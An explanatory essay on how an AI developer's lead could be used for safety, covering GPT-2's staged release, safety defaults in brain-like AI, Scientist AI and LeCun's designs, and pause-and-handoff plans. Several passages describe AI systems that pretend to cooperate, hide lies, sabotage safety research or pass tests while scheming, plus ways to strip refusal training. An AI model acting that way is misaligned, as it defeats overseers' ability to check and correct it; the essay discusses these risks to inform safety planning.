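Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, and that they had just shown it was not, despite being beginners. They said that since many others could do the same, keeping their model private would not stop people who meant harm from getting one, while publishing it would help researchers build detectors. They had emailed GPT-2's developers with technical questions and received no reply. OpenAI's policy staff, who had talked at length with Leahy, did not know about Gokaslan and Cohen's project beforehand.

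Larger models followed. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters by August and published the code but not the weights. In September researchers at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and let users choose a style for the text, such as that of posts on a conspiracy theory forum. The Grover team released its largest model the same month.

Google gave outsiders free computing even though it was itself cautious about releasing language models. Shevlane attributes this to commercial interest. For a while it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on Google's own chips than on Nvidia's, and each project that did so advertised the fact. Even if a laboratory persuades its direct rivals to wait, a supplier may help outsiders catch up by giving them free computing.

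### Whether the delay prevented harm

Many researchers in 2019 thought the episode was a publicity exercise. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract attention. Anima Anandkumar, in a reaction collected by Packt Hub, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Suspicion grew the next month, when OpenAI set up a for-profit division.

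The critics were right that the method was not new and that OpenAI wanted attention. It had briefed journalists before most researchers could see the work, and its staff admitted to a symbolic motive. But a company that wants publicity can also have good grounds for caution, and OpenAI went on to spend months negotiating agreements, testing detectors and searching for misuse, most of which drew little press coverage. The critics' more lasting point is that a false alarm may lead the public to take the next warning less seriously.

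The delay had some effect, although others said that replication made it pointless. It took just over six months from the announcement until the public could download a comparable model, and Shevlane, who calls the episode a "partial success", puts the delay at four to seven months. The public waited longer than OpenAI's lead lasted, because several groups that had matched GPT-2 kept their models private. The AI company Hugging Face trained its own version and promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the danger was exaggerated.

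Still, the delay probably prevented little harm. From late August anyone could download a model about as good as the full GPT-2, and by November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing the full model in the spring would probably not have done much damage either, though a few months is a short test and by August the public had already had half a year of warning. GPT-2 also needed several attempts to produce a convincing text and could not reliably keep to a theme, so a propagandist who could afford to hire writers had little use for it.

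Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, came to a similar view. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him comparing the decision to an investment, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20. OpenAI had correctly predicted machine-written spam and propaganda, but the model it withheld was too weak to cause much of either.

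### Whether the delay taught anything

OpenAI's decision looks better as a rehearsal, which is how Shlegeris had defended it to Leahy. One of OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that laboratories had to start changing their habits while it seemed like a joke, or they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* made a related argument at the time, that AI research can only continue sustainably if researchers consider misuse before they release a model.

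This also explains why OpenAI went ahead with the last stage as planned. By November larger models were already public, so withholding its own could hardly protect anyone. The senior member of OpenAI acknowledged to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI could have released everything in September, but it kept to the schedule to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". It also hoped the full model would help researchers working on detection.

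The precedent had some effect. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook each held back language models or other systems over the following year because of possible risks. He thinks companies found this easier than universities did because managers can block a release and public relations staff have reasons to want it blocked. But these companies also had commercial reasons to keep models private, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's example influenced them.

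OpenAI also learned about running a staged release, mostly from what went wrong. It had given too few researchers useful access. The Grover team and the Brown students both wanted to study GPT-2, and they built and published their own models because they could not. A developer who wants to delay replication should therefore let more people examine the system without giving them a copy. OpenAI did this better with its next model, GPT-3, which outsiders could use through an online interface while the weights stayed with the company.

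The company had also released too much at the start. Leahy told Shevlane that the code OpenAI published in February was "basically 80% of what you need". The smallest model was safe in terms of what it could write, as OpenAI had thought, but it had the same design as the largest, so anyone who studied it could see how to build the larger models. This gave away little in 2019, because other laboratories already used transformers and the main obstacle was the cost of training.

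An inventor with a new architecture would give away far more than OpenAI did with GPT-2, because even a small downloadable version would reveal the whole idea on the first day. The inventor would have to stage access rather than model size, adding testers as the first ones found problems and the inventor dealt with them. Anthropic's early restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, were closer to this than to the GPT-2 release.

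The inventor would also have less reason to trust the results of each stage. GPT-2's credibility scores rose gradually with size, so each version was a fair guide to the next. If a new kind of system improves as abruptly as in the scenario Byrnes takes seriously, months of harmless use of a small version would be very little evidence about how the large one would behave.

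## The case for building safety into the first version

When a small version of a system is a poor guide to a larger one, the inventor can't count on finding problems in use and fixing them later. It may be better to make the system safe before anyone else sees it, in a way that followers will copy. A safety default is a safety feature that is on in the first version unless someone removes it. Carry-over means that a follower keeps the safety default.

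While a design exists only on the inventor's computers, changing it may take a few days. Once other companies have written software for it and sold products based on it, a change would force them to redo much of that work. Followers also tend to copy a working design whole, because it takes time to find out which parts they could leave out. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices limit later ones even after the original reasons for them have gone.

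Safety features carry over to followers' systems only if the followers can see the design. Leads most often end when a rival makes the discovery independently, without copying anything. An inventor who keeps the architecture secret therefore gives up most of the carry-over, at least while the secret lasts. The safety features still protect the inventor's own users, and they will be part of the design if the inventor publishes it later.

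### How a design becomes the standard

In the 1970s James Utterback and William Abernathy studied how products change as an industry matures. In *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, Utterback describes three phases. In the "fluid" phase, companies try very different designs and make them with general-purpose, easily adapted equipment. In the "transitional" phase, at least one design sells well enough for companies to start standardising. The "specific" phase begins when a dominant design emerges, a form that most makers and customers come to treat as normal. Companies then compete mainly on price and build specialised factories, where even a minor change to the product can require many other changes. Murmann and Frenken (2006), reviewing later research, describe how companies shift their effort at this point from improving the product to improving how they make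 it.

One of Utterback's examples is the sealed refrigeration unit. In many early electric refrigerators, an outside motor drove the compressor through a shaft, and the refrigerant, often a poisonous gas, could leak around the shaft. A sealed unit encloses the motor and compressor in one casing. This made refrigerators safer, but manufacturers also wanted sealed units because they needed less maintenance.

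However, the first refrigerators did not have sealed units. A dominant design usually emerges after years of experiment, and Utterback notes that companies in the fluid phase are vulnerable to rivals who quickly imitate and improve on their work. So the first working design may influence the standard without becoming it. Utterback also cites George White's suggestion that dominant designs remove technical limits without imposing strict new ones. A safety feature that made an AI system much slower or less capable would not fit that description.

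Software is easier to change than a factory, so path dependence may be weaker in AI, but the evidence is mixed. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* observes that several newer architectures, including Mamba and xLSTM, perform about as well as the transformer but not much better. Most developers have stayed with transformers, for which they already have the software and expertise. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recalls in *AGI Ruin* that for decades most neural networks used a component called a sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler one worked better. The replacement was also easy to fit, so they switched. Similarly, a safety default is more likely to last if developers would gain little by removing it.

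### Where safety can go

An inventor can build safety into a system at several layers. The table lists them from hardest to easiest to remove for someone who already has the model's weights. It also shows what a follower building its own version would have to do.

| Layer | Example | With the weights | Building a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The system keeps no memory between questions | Redesign it and probably retrain it | Find another design that works |
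| Training goal | Training rewards accurate probabilities, not pleasing answers | Retrain much of the model | Choose another goal and make it work |
| Training data | The developer leaves out research on making viruses deadlier | Collect the missing material and train on it | Include the material from the start |
| Trained behaviour | The model refuses to help build weapons | Train it briefly on examples of compliance | Skip that stage of training |
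| Filters | A second program blocks dangerous answers | Switch the program off | Do not write the program |

The order is approximate. Leaving out data is a good obstacle to a hobbyist who downloads the weights, but it does little to stop a laboratory that trains its own model. Someone can also get around a feature of the architecture without changing it, for instance with a program that saves the system's answers and feeds them back in as memory.

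Trained behaviour is easy to remove because the training usually changes a model only slightly. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes the later stages of training a language model as favouring some of the patterns the model has already learned over others. When developers train a model on human ratings, they often add a penalty to keep it close to the original. So the unwanted patterns are probably still there, and a little more training can bring them back.

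### Byrnes on the reward system of brain-like AI

Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a kind of AI that nobody has built and that would learn by the same broad methods as the human brain. He expects it to have a model that predicts what will happen and a "critic" that estimates how rewarding each possible plan would be. A reward function, written in ordinary code, would score what actually happens, and the critic would learn from the scores. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem do most of this scoring in people, where pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good.

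Today's language models learn mostly by imitating human text, and Byrnes thinks they pick up much of their decent behaviour that way. A brain-like system would learn only facts from watching people. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but it would not come to care about fairness or about the man. All its desires would ultimately come from its reward function. Byrnes expects such a system to treat people as objects to exploit unless programmers write a reward function that makes it care about them, and he says nobody yet knows how to write one.

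If programmers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught, because a lie that nobody notices brings no penalty. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, and that all behaviorist reward functions would eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate.

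Byrnes's alternative is a reward function that also depends on what the system is thinking. He uses spiders to explain how this might work. Evolution could give the brain a circuit that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a spider out of view. If only the sight of it felt bad, people could stop the bad feeling by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain has a learned predictor that feeds into the reward system and treats the thought of a nearby spider much like the sight of one. He thinks compassion works in a similar way, which is why people feel bad about a friend's suffering even when the friend is far away. An AI built this way might get a penalty for planning a harm that no camera would record.

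Byrnes guesses that the human reward function produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but he has not worked out what those lines are. Even a good reward function might not be enough, because the system chooses plans using the critic, which only approximates the reward. If the critic wrongly approved a plan to rewrite the reward function, the correction would come too late.

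The system would need some reward function to learn anything useful, but that function would not have to be safe. A follower could delete the code for compassion and reward the system for making money instead. The follower might see no difference at first, because a system that is only pretending to cooperate behaves well until it has an opportunity not to.

Byrnes also gives a reason why the first version might matter more than any later one. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty would lie in making it useful at all. He compares this to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it well beyond that takes little extra work. Programmers could then make the system bigger and faster, and run many copies.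 Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He puts the calendar time from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent at two years or less, and does not rule out it happening within a single training run.

He also expects training to take only about one gaming graphics card and perhaps a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then build such a system once they knew how, so an inventor who planned to fix safety problems in the second version might never get the chance.

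These numbers are guesses, based mainly on Byrnes's view of how the brain works, and many commenters on his essay doubted them. One commenter thought the brain's method was probably too intricate for anyone to discover all at once. Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools, like a search engine, rather than find the new design themselves. If he is wrong about that, several companies may find the design at about the same time.

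### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, the means to act and goals of its own. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals, and could act only by answering questions with probabilities.

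The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and gives each one a weight:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first term on the right measures how well the theory fits the data. The second is larger for simpler theories, because it shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights.

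Averaging the theories' predictions makes the system cautious. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally simple, but a proposed action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm under one and a 20% chance under the other. The average is about 10%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action. A model trained in the usual way might learn only the first theory and let the action through.

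The system would also separate what people write from what is true. If its training data included the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system would treat as fact only that somebody wrote it. It would then estimate how likely the claim is to be true and consider other reasons the author might have had for writing it. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict what a person would say, which may be a mistake or a lie.

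Several features aim to stop goals from emerging. The system starts afresh with each question, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. Its training score depends only on a fixed set of data, not on what happens after people read its answers. Users can also ask for a prediction on the assumption that nobody will see it, which removes any advantage in making a self-fulfilling prediction.

A follower would find the system's honesty much harder to remove than its lack of goals. The follower could not simply switch off the honest training objective, because the predictor exists only as a result of that training. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn the system into an agent from outside. A simple program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carry out the answers. They suggest using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous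 questions and answers, but a follower could leave that copy out.

When Bengio and his colleagues published the design, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in specialised fields. In the near term, Bengio's team planned to adapt an existing model into a guardrail for other AI systems. In July 2026, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a mathematical argument for the full design, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The proof shows that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with and certain assumptions about how training proceeds hold. It does not cover the agents that people might build around the predictor.

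Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his approach changes only the training objective and how developers process the data, and that the same mathematics could produce an agent with similar guarantees. If he is right, the alignment tax could be low, and followers would have less reason to build an unsafe agent out of the predictor.

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep AI systems' goals and add safety rules alongside them. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave while at Meta and New York University, LeCun (2024) aims to build systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". In slides from a year earlier, LeCun (2023) divides the system into modules. One module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts the results of each action, and a cost module computes "discomfort". An actor then searches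 for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

Part of the cost measures how far the system is from finishing its task, and another part is a guardrail, a fixed penalty for states that the designers want to avoid. Suppose a kitchen robot's cost is one point for each second it takes to bring a knife to the table, plus 100 points if it carries the blade close to a person. A direct route takes 20 seconds but passes a child, so its cost is 120 points. A detour takes 35 seconds and has a cost of 35 points, so the robot takes the detour. The system checks the penalty every time it plans, whereas a language model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still comply with a cleverly worded one.

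The same example shows how easily someone could remove the guardrail. Without the penalty, the robot plans exactly as before and finishes 15 seconds sooner, so the alignment tax is 15 seconds.

The guardrail also works only if the designers penalise the right things and the world model predicts them. A commenter on *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* warns that many simple choices of cost could lead a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. If human pain were a cost, for instance, the system might keep everyone sedated. Byrnes argues more generally in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the architecture might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone first solves the hard problem of what to put in the fixed part of the cost module. This problem is much the same as the missing reward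 function in his own design.

### When a follower keeps the safe part

A follower who has copied a system can keep a safety feature or remove it. Let V be what the system is worth to the follower without the feature. If the follower keeps the feature, it gains the benefit it sees, B, and pays the alignment tax, T, so it ends up with V + B − T. If it removes the feature, it pays the cost of removal, R, and ends up with V − R. Keeping the feature is better when

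B + R > T

B includes whatever the follower expects to gain from the feature, such as fewer accidents or easier sales. It excludes dangers the follower does not believe in, and harm to other people unless the law or customers make the follower pay for it.

Suppose the safe part is structural, like the Scientist AI's training goal. It brings the follower $2 million a year in benefits and costs $5 million a year in extra computing. Removing it would mean retraining the system for $10 million. In the first year, removal would cost $12 million in retraining and lost benefits, more than the $5 million saved, so the follower keeps it. Now suppose the safe part is a filter that brings the same benefits but costs $3 million a year to run. An engineer can remove it in a few days for $50,000. Removal would then cost $2.05 million in the first year, less than the $3 million saved, so the follower removes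 the filter even though it costs less to run than the structural part.

The follower bears the tax every year but has to remove the structural feature only once. If it plans n years ahead, it keeps the feature when 2n + 10 > 5n, which holds for up to about three years and four months. A follower with a longer horizon would do better to remove the feature now. Removal also becomes easier for everyone if one developer retrains the system without the safe part and publishes the new weights, because the others then only have to download them.

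A follower who builds its own version from a published description saves work by leaving out a filter, but a structural feature may still be hard to leave out because the follower has to find another design that works.

The surest way to get followers to keep a safety feature is to make its benefit to them greater than its tax, because they would then keep it even if removing it took no effort. The sealed refrigeration unit met this condition, and so did training on human feedback, which made language models more useful as well as better behaved. Byrnes, however, expects the alignment tax to be high for brain-like AI. An inventor could also make a safety feature harder to remove by tying it closely to the rest of the system, but would then have trouble correcting it.

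### Designing for unknown failures

Yudkowsky, however, uses the story of the sigmoids to argue that simple, reliable methods for making AI safe may exist, but nobody has a textbook from the future that explains which ones work. He argues that the first developers of a dangerous system will have to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids in an attempt that has to succeed. Utterback's research supports part of this worry. He finds that people in a new industry do not yet know which aspects of performance will matter. An inventor may likewise guard against the wrong danger, and if the safety feature is hard to remove, followers could be stuck with the mistake.

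The first version that others can copy sets the pattern, and it need not be the first version that runs. During a lead of a few months, the inventor can build several versions in private, provoke failures in each, and change the design while changes are still easy. The inventor can also predict some failures from the design alone. For example, a penalty for detected lies might teach a brain-like system to hide its lies.

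When the inventor can't predict the failures, it makes sense to build general protections into the system's structure and keep specific rules easy to change. A complete record of what the system does, or a reliable way to stop and correct it, would help with many kinds of failure. A list of forbidden topics will probably need revision within weeks, so it belongs in a filter, even though followers can easily remove it there.

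Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning while people use it. Private testing would be less useful for such a system, because it would gradually become different from the one that passed the tests. A commenter on his essay hopes that such systems will learn badly before they learn well, which would give their makers some failures to study. But if Byrnes is right that one training run might be enough to reach superintelligence, there may be no weak version to study. He therefore wants researchers to work out the safety methods before this kind of AI looks impressive.

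## The case for spending the lead on alignment work

Unlike Byrnes, some researchers expect the most valuable safety work to come late, once a company has a nearly dangerous system. They advise the leading company to keep improving its system until that point, then stop and use the rest of its lead for alignment work while rivals catch up. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls this burning the lead.

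Waiting to pause lets researchers study the kind of system they are worried about instead of guessing from weaker ones, and the system can do much of the research itself. Suppose AI doubles a safety team's output today and will multiply it by twenty near the danger point. A three-month pause uses up three months of the company's lead whenever it happens, but it yields the equivalent of six months of unaided work if taken now and five years if taken near the danger point.

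This calculation leaves out preparatory work. A company without good tests for deception when the pause begins will spend the first weeks building them. The system is also most likely to be able to deceive its developers when they rely on it most. So the argument supports saving most of the lead for the end, but not putting off all safety work until then.

### From Karnofsky's scenarios to Greenblatt's plans

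Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through an early version of this idea in a series of essays in 2022. He asked what a company should do if it were about to build extremely powerful AI and was months ahead of everyone else. It would first have to make safe, roughly human-level systems. It would then have to reduce the risk that somebody else deployed dangerous ones, which its own systems could help it do.

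Karnofsky later wrote that a lead of several months could allow a huge amount of automated alignment research. If the research failed, the same systems might at least produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. He thought only months might separate human-level AI from something far more capable, but that human-level systems could do a lot in that time. He also saw that a company could abuse the argument: until its systems are actually dangerous, it can always say that it must move fast now to do good later, and outsiders have no reliable way to judge its leaders. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

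According to Alexander, people in AI safety mostly prepared for this kind of plan until about 2023, because they thought a global pause was very unlikely. Public concern after the release of ChatGPT made a pause seem more achievable, and many of them began campaigning for one.

In October 2025, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, included the idea in a set of five plans. The plans differ in how much the people in power are willing to do about the risk, and so in how much time there is for safety work.

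| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperate internationally | About ten years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that does little to help | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone | None to speak of |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has data to check them against. They also don't measure how much an extra month of lead would reduce the risk, because the plans differ in more than time. Under Plan A, governments care enough to sign and enforce an agreement, while under Plan E almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk, and part of the difference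 between the estimates must come from that.

Although Plan A looked by far the safest, Greenblatt concluded that people worried about AI should put most of their effort into improving Plans C and D. This makes sense if the world is unlikely to get Plan A. It also means much depends on the leaders and staff of a few companies.

Plan D shows how a company can have a lead and get nothing from it. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes such a company, where ten employees take the danger seriously and have perhaps 3% of the computing power. Their colleagues will remove any safety measure that uses many resources or gets in the way. One commenter thought 0.3% was more realistic, and added that almost every useful measure disturbs someone else's work.

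### The 2026 roadmap

The most detailed version of the plan is the Alignment Roadmap, published in July 2026 as a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. That scenario describes Plan A, in which governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement covers the case where no such agreement exists and a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen developed it and describe it as rough working notes. They assume that the company's leaders would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk, such as slowing down for several months, but would still lean towards pressing ahead.

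They divide the period into four phases. During preparation, AI systems are too weak to be a major danger by themselves or to transform safety research. This phase ends when AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. In the mitigation phase, the systems can do a lot of useful safety work, but they are also capable enough that some might be scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing other aims. The company keeps making them more capable, guards against sabotage, and gets as much safety research out of them as it can.

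The pause comes next and uses up most of the lead. The handoff follows, when people let the AI systems run further AI and safety research largely without human checking. From then on, the systems would also make most of the strategic decisions.

Greenblatt and Larsen would normally start the pause when the company's systems are capable enough that a handoff would work if they were also aligned. At a minimum, the systems would need to be able to automate both AI research and continuing safety research. Stopping much earlier would give the company weaker help, while going much further would make the systems more dangerous and harder for people to follow, so the extra ability may not produce much more trustworthy research. This assumes the risk before the threshold is fairly low compared with the risk after it. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some chance of losing control on the way there because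 doing so leaves more time to make the handoff safe.

A company with an unusually long lead could also pause earlier without falling behind. So could a company with poor security, if its rivals make most of their progress by stealing its models and methods. Those rivals would slow down when it did, so the company would lose almost none of its lead by slowing down early, and it would have more time in total.

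The company has fairly definite work to do during the pause. It must find out whether its systems are scheming, since a scheming system could behave well on every test. Researchers can practise by building models with known faults and checking whether their methods find and remove the faults. The company then needs tests of whether a system follows instructions, accepts correction and shows good judgement. It can train the systems on some of these tests and hold back the rest. If the systems also improve on the held-back tests, they have probably learned more than how to pass tests.

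The company cannot spend its whole lead on alignment work before the handoff, because its AI systems will then need time to design their successors carefully. Suppose the company has a six-month lead and pauses for all six months. Its systems may be well aligned by the end, but a rival has caught up and is building successors as fast as it can. The company's systems would have to skip their own safety checks to keep up. If the company pauses for four months instead, its systems can use the remaining two months to be more careful than the rival.

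Even careful successors do not remove the danger from less careful developers. If the alignment tax is low, the company can give its methods to competitors, who have little reason to refuse them. If the tax stays high, competitors who are racing will not use the methods. The company would then have to stay ahead of them indefinitely, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. Greenblatt and Larsen list sabotage as a possibility and count the company taking over the world as a form of it. The AI Futures Project warns that even a successful race would leave a tiny group, perhaps one person, controlling the only superintelligent systems for some months.

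Greenblatt and Larsen concede that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. They still recommend it as the best use of limited time when other developers would take even greater risks, but they expect companies to do something less sensible in practice.

AI companies have not publicly adopted the last step as policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Amodei rejects surrendering control to AI, as do Jan Leike at Anthropic and Boaz Barak at OpenAI. Barak would use AI monitors to help people stay in control, but this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and he does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz also dislikes handoff, but he thinks the companies have no better plan for superintelligence and that the only better course is not to build it. If a company refuses to hand off, a pause can still produce safety research,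 but people will have to check it, which greatly reduces how much of it the company can use.

### How much work has to fit into the lead

Supporters of an early handoff sometimes justify it with a calculation. Suppose a rival is three months from building dangerously powerful AI. To deal with that, the leader might need its own systems to be much more powerful and also safe, which could take breakthroughs in machine learning and philosophy that would occupy human researchers for 25 to 125 years. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the ratio of work to time is

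25 ÷ 0.25 = 100, or 125 ÷ 0.25 = 500

The AI systems would therefore have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as today's researchers. The proposed speed-up has three main parts. An AI might think 50 times as fast as a person. A company might run 100,000 copies where the field has 1,000 human researchers, which supporters count as a further factor of 10 to 20. Working day and night would contribute another factor of three. Multiplied together, these give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000 times, well above what is needed.

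The factor of 10 to 20 for extra copies is the weakest. It is a guess at how much a hundred times as many workers would speed up research, given that many steps have to wait for earlier ones. It could easily be too high. Copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the thousandth copy to review an idea may add little, and chips used to run more copies are not available for experiments. Without this factor the speed-up is 150, which covers 25 years of work but not 125.

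The calculation also leaves out the parts of research that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as waiting for a training run to finish. If these make up 5% of the 25 years, they take 15 months, five times the whole lead, even if the rest takes no time at all. To fit 25 years of research into three months, they have to make up less than 1% of the total, and to fit 125 years, less than 0.2%.

In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 debate with Greenblatt, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises a similar doubt about AI research in general. He has long expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to hold research back, however many AI researchers a company can run. Alignment research may depend less on enormous training runs than capability research does, but it still needs experiments, especially to test whether a method keeps working on larger models.

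Human checking would slow the research much more. To judge a new theory, people have to read it, learn its methods and develop a feel for where it might be wrong, which can take nearly as long as doing the work. On one estimate, AI systems whose work people check properly might speed up this kind of research about tenfold, so three months would yield two and a half years of research. That is far less than 25 years, which is why supporters of the calculation want to hand off early. But it is much more than people could do in three months unaided, and a company could get it without trusting its systems completely.

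The calculation's starting figure of 25 years of alignment work is as uncertain as the speed-up. Nobody knows whether the work would take five years or 500. If it takes only five, a speed-up of 20 is enough to finish it in three months, and a cautious leader could keep people involved throughout.

An inventor with little computing power would get far less alignment work out of the lead than a large company would. On the same assumptions, ten copies running through a three-month pause would do 375 person-years of work, equivalent to a team of ten working for about 37 years. A field of 1,000 people working for 25 years would do 25,000 person-years. The inventor could try to borrow computing power, but the lender might want to know what it was for.

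The plan also depends on a system improving gradually enough for its developer to notice the threshold and stop there. If a new kind of system improves as abruptly as Byrnes thinks possible, a single training run will take it from too weak to help with safety research to too dangerous to trust.

### Whether AI can do research that is hard to check

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, notes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. That is strong evidence that AI can do very difficult research. But people and computers can check a proof step by step, and much alignment research has no such test. For example, nobody can directly check whether a training method will keep a system honest once it is far more capable than any existing system.

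Greenblatt and Larsen think this is the ability most likely to hold up a handoff. Companies have a commercial reason to train AI to write software, and the results are fairly easy to score with a program. They have less reason to train good judgement on philosophical or strategic questions, and few ways to score it. A company's systems could therefore automate AI research while they are still poor at deciding which safety methods to trust.

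The company might not notice if its AI systems' safety research were untrustworthy. Suppose the systems do excellent work on everything the company can check and show no signs of bad intentions. They may be aligned and good at safety research, they may mean well but produce persuasive research with subtle mistakes, or they may be scheming. Ordinary tests would give the same results in all three cases.

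Greenblatt and Larsen suggest better tests. Researchers can ask a system to solve a problem that experts have solved but not published, and compare its answer with theirs. They can also remove an idea from a model's knowledge, or train a model on a limited set of texts, and see whether it rediscovers the idea. These tests let the company measure research judgement without waiting years to see who was right. However, they use problems people have already solved, while the systems will have to work on unsolved ones. A scheming system could also do well on the tests and still sabotage the real work.

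The systems may not need to be superhuman at this, however. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be enough for them to reason about these questions as well as several leading figures in the field, even though those people disagree with one another a great deal. If so, the main difficulty is telling whether a system has reached that standard and is really trying to help.

Some safety advocates want to build training tasks now to improve this kind of reasoning. A company could then get the judgement it needs from a smaller, less dangerous model, and would have more of its lead left for testing. But better reasoning about strategy might also make a system better at scheming, or help a company's leaders seize power. Whether the training helps on balance depends on whether the company stops at the smaller model.

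### Whether the leader knows its lead

A company has to decide how long to pause without knowing when rivals will catch up. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* points out that companies that are behind have the same problem, since one laboratory can hardly tell that another is far ahead.

Suppose a company believes it is six months ahead, and plans to pause for four months and keep two for after the handoff. If the nearest rival is only three months behind, it catches up a month before the pause is due to end. The company then has to hand off to systems it has not finished checking, start scaling again, or let the rival pass. If the company instead believes that a six-month lead is only three months, it may skip tests it had time for.

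Past gaps between companies may also overstate the time available. If a rival's own AI has tripled the speed of its research, the rival can do in one month what used to take three. The leader's AI would speed up its research too, but the leader wouldn't be using it to stay ahead during the pause.

If a company's AI systems cannot finish the safety work before the deadline, the company will be tempted to train more capable ones. Training them would use up more of the lead, leaving less time to test them and more reason to train still larger ones. Deciding in advance when to begin the pause and at what level of capability to stop training would help the company avoid this.

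The lead may be too short from the start. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead. It argues that, as things stand, Anthropic would have less than a month left to use. Test scores suggested a ten-week lead for November 2026, but testing and a margin for uncertainty could use up all of it.

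The AI Futures Project also expects whoever wins the race to have only a small lead, and does not expect the winner to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a partial exception to the second prediction, but it is much shorter than the pause Greenblatt and Larsen have in mind.

Companies could pause for longer by stopping together. In Alexander's version of the plan, the companies that take alignment seriously agree to pause together for the length of their joint lead over the nearest company that does not. If two such companies are a week apart but both are two months ahead of the third, neither could safely pause alone for more than a week, but together they could pause for two months. The commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggests that laboratories find ways to prove how far ahead they are without revealing how they got there, and promise in advance to give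 way to a rival that is clearly ahead.

### Letting rivals overtake

A responsible leader could also permanently stop improving its systems, even when rivals pass it. Greenblatt and Larsen call this self-immolation. The company would put all its staff and computing power into safety research, then offer the results to whoever took the lead. It would not have to hand off to systems it did not trust. By giving up a position worth a lot of money, it would also show governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously.

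The main objection is that the new leader might ignore the research, because a developer in a hurry might not spend even a few weeks on it. The old leader would also no longer be building the more capable systems, and its methods might stop working on them. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would allow it, because chief executives strongly prefer to stay ahead.

But Greenblatt and Larsen warn companies to be suspicious of the claim that rivals would waste the research, because it is convenient for anyone who wants to stay in front. They think it quite plausible that stopping will look obviously right in hindsight. Shlegeris gives some reason to think rivals might use the research. Even an irresponsible leading company may have a few worried employees, and he suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety methods those employees could bring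 in. The methods would have to be simple and take few resources, so that a small team could introduce them without much support.

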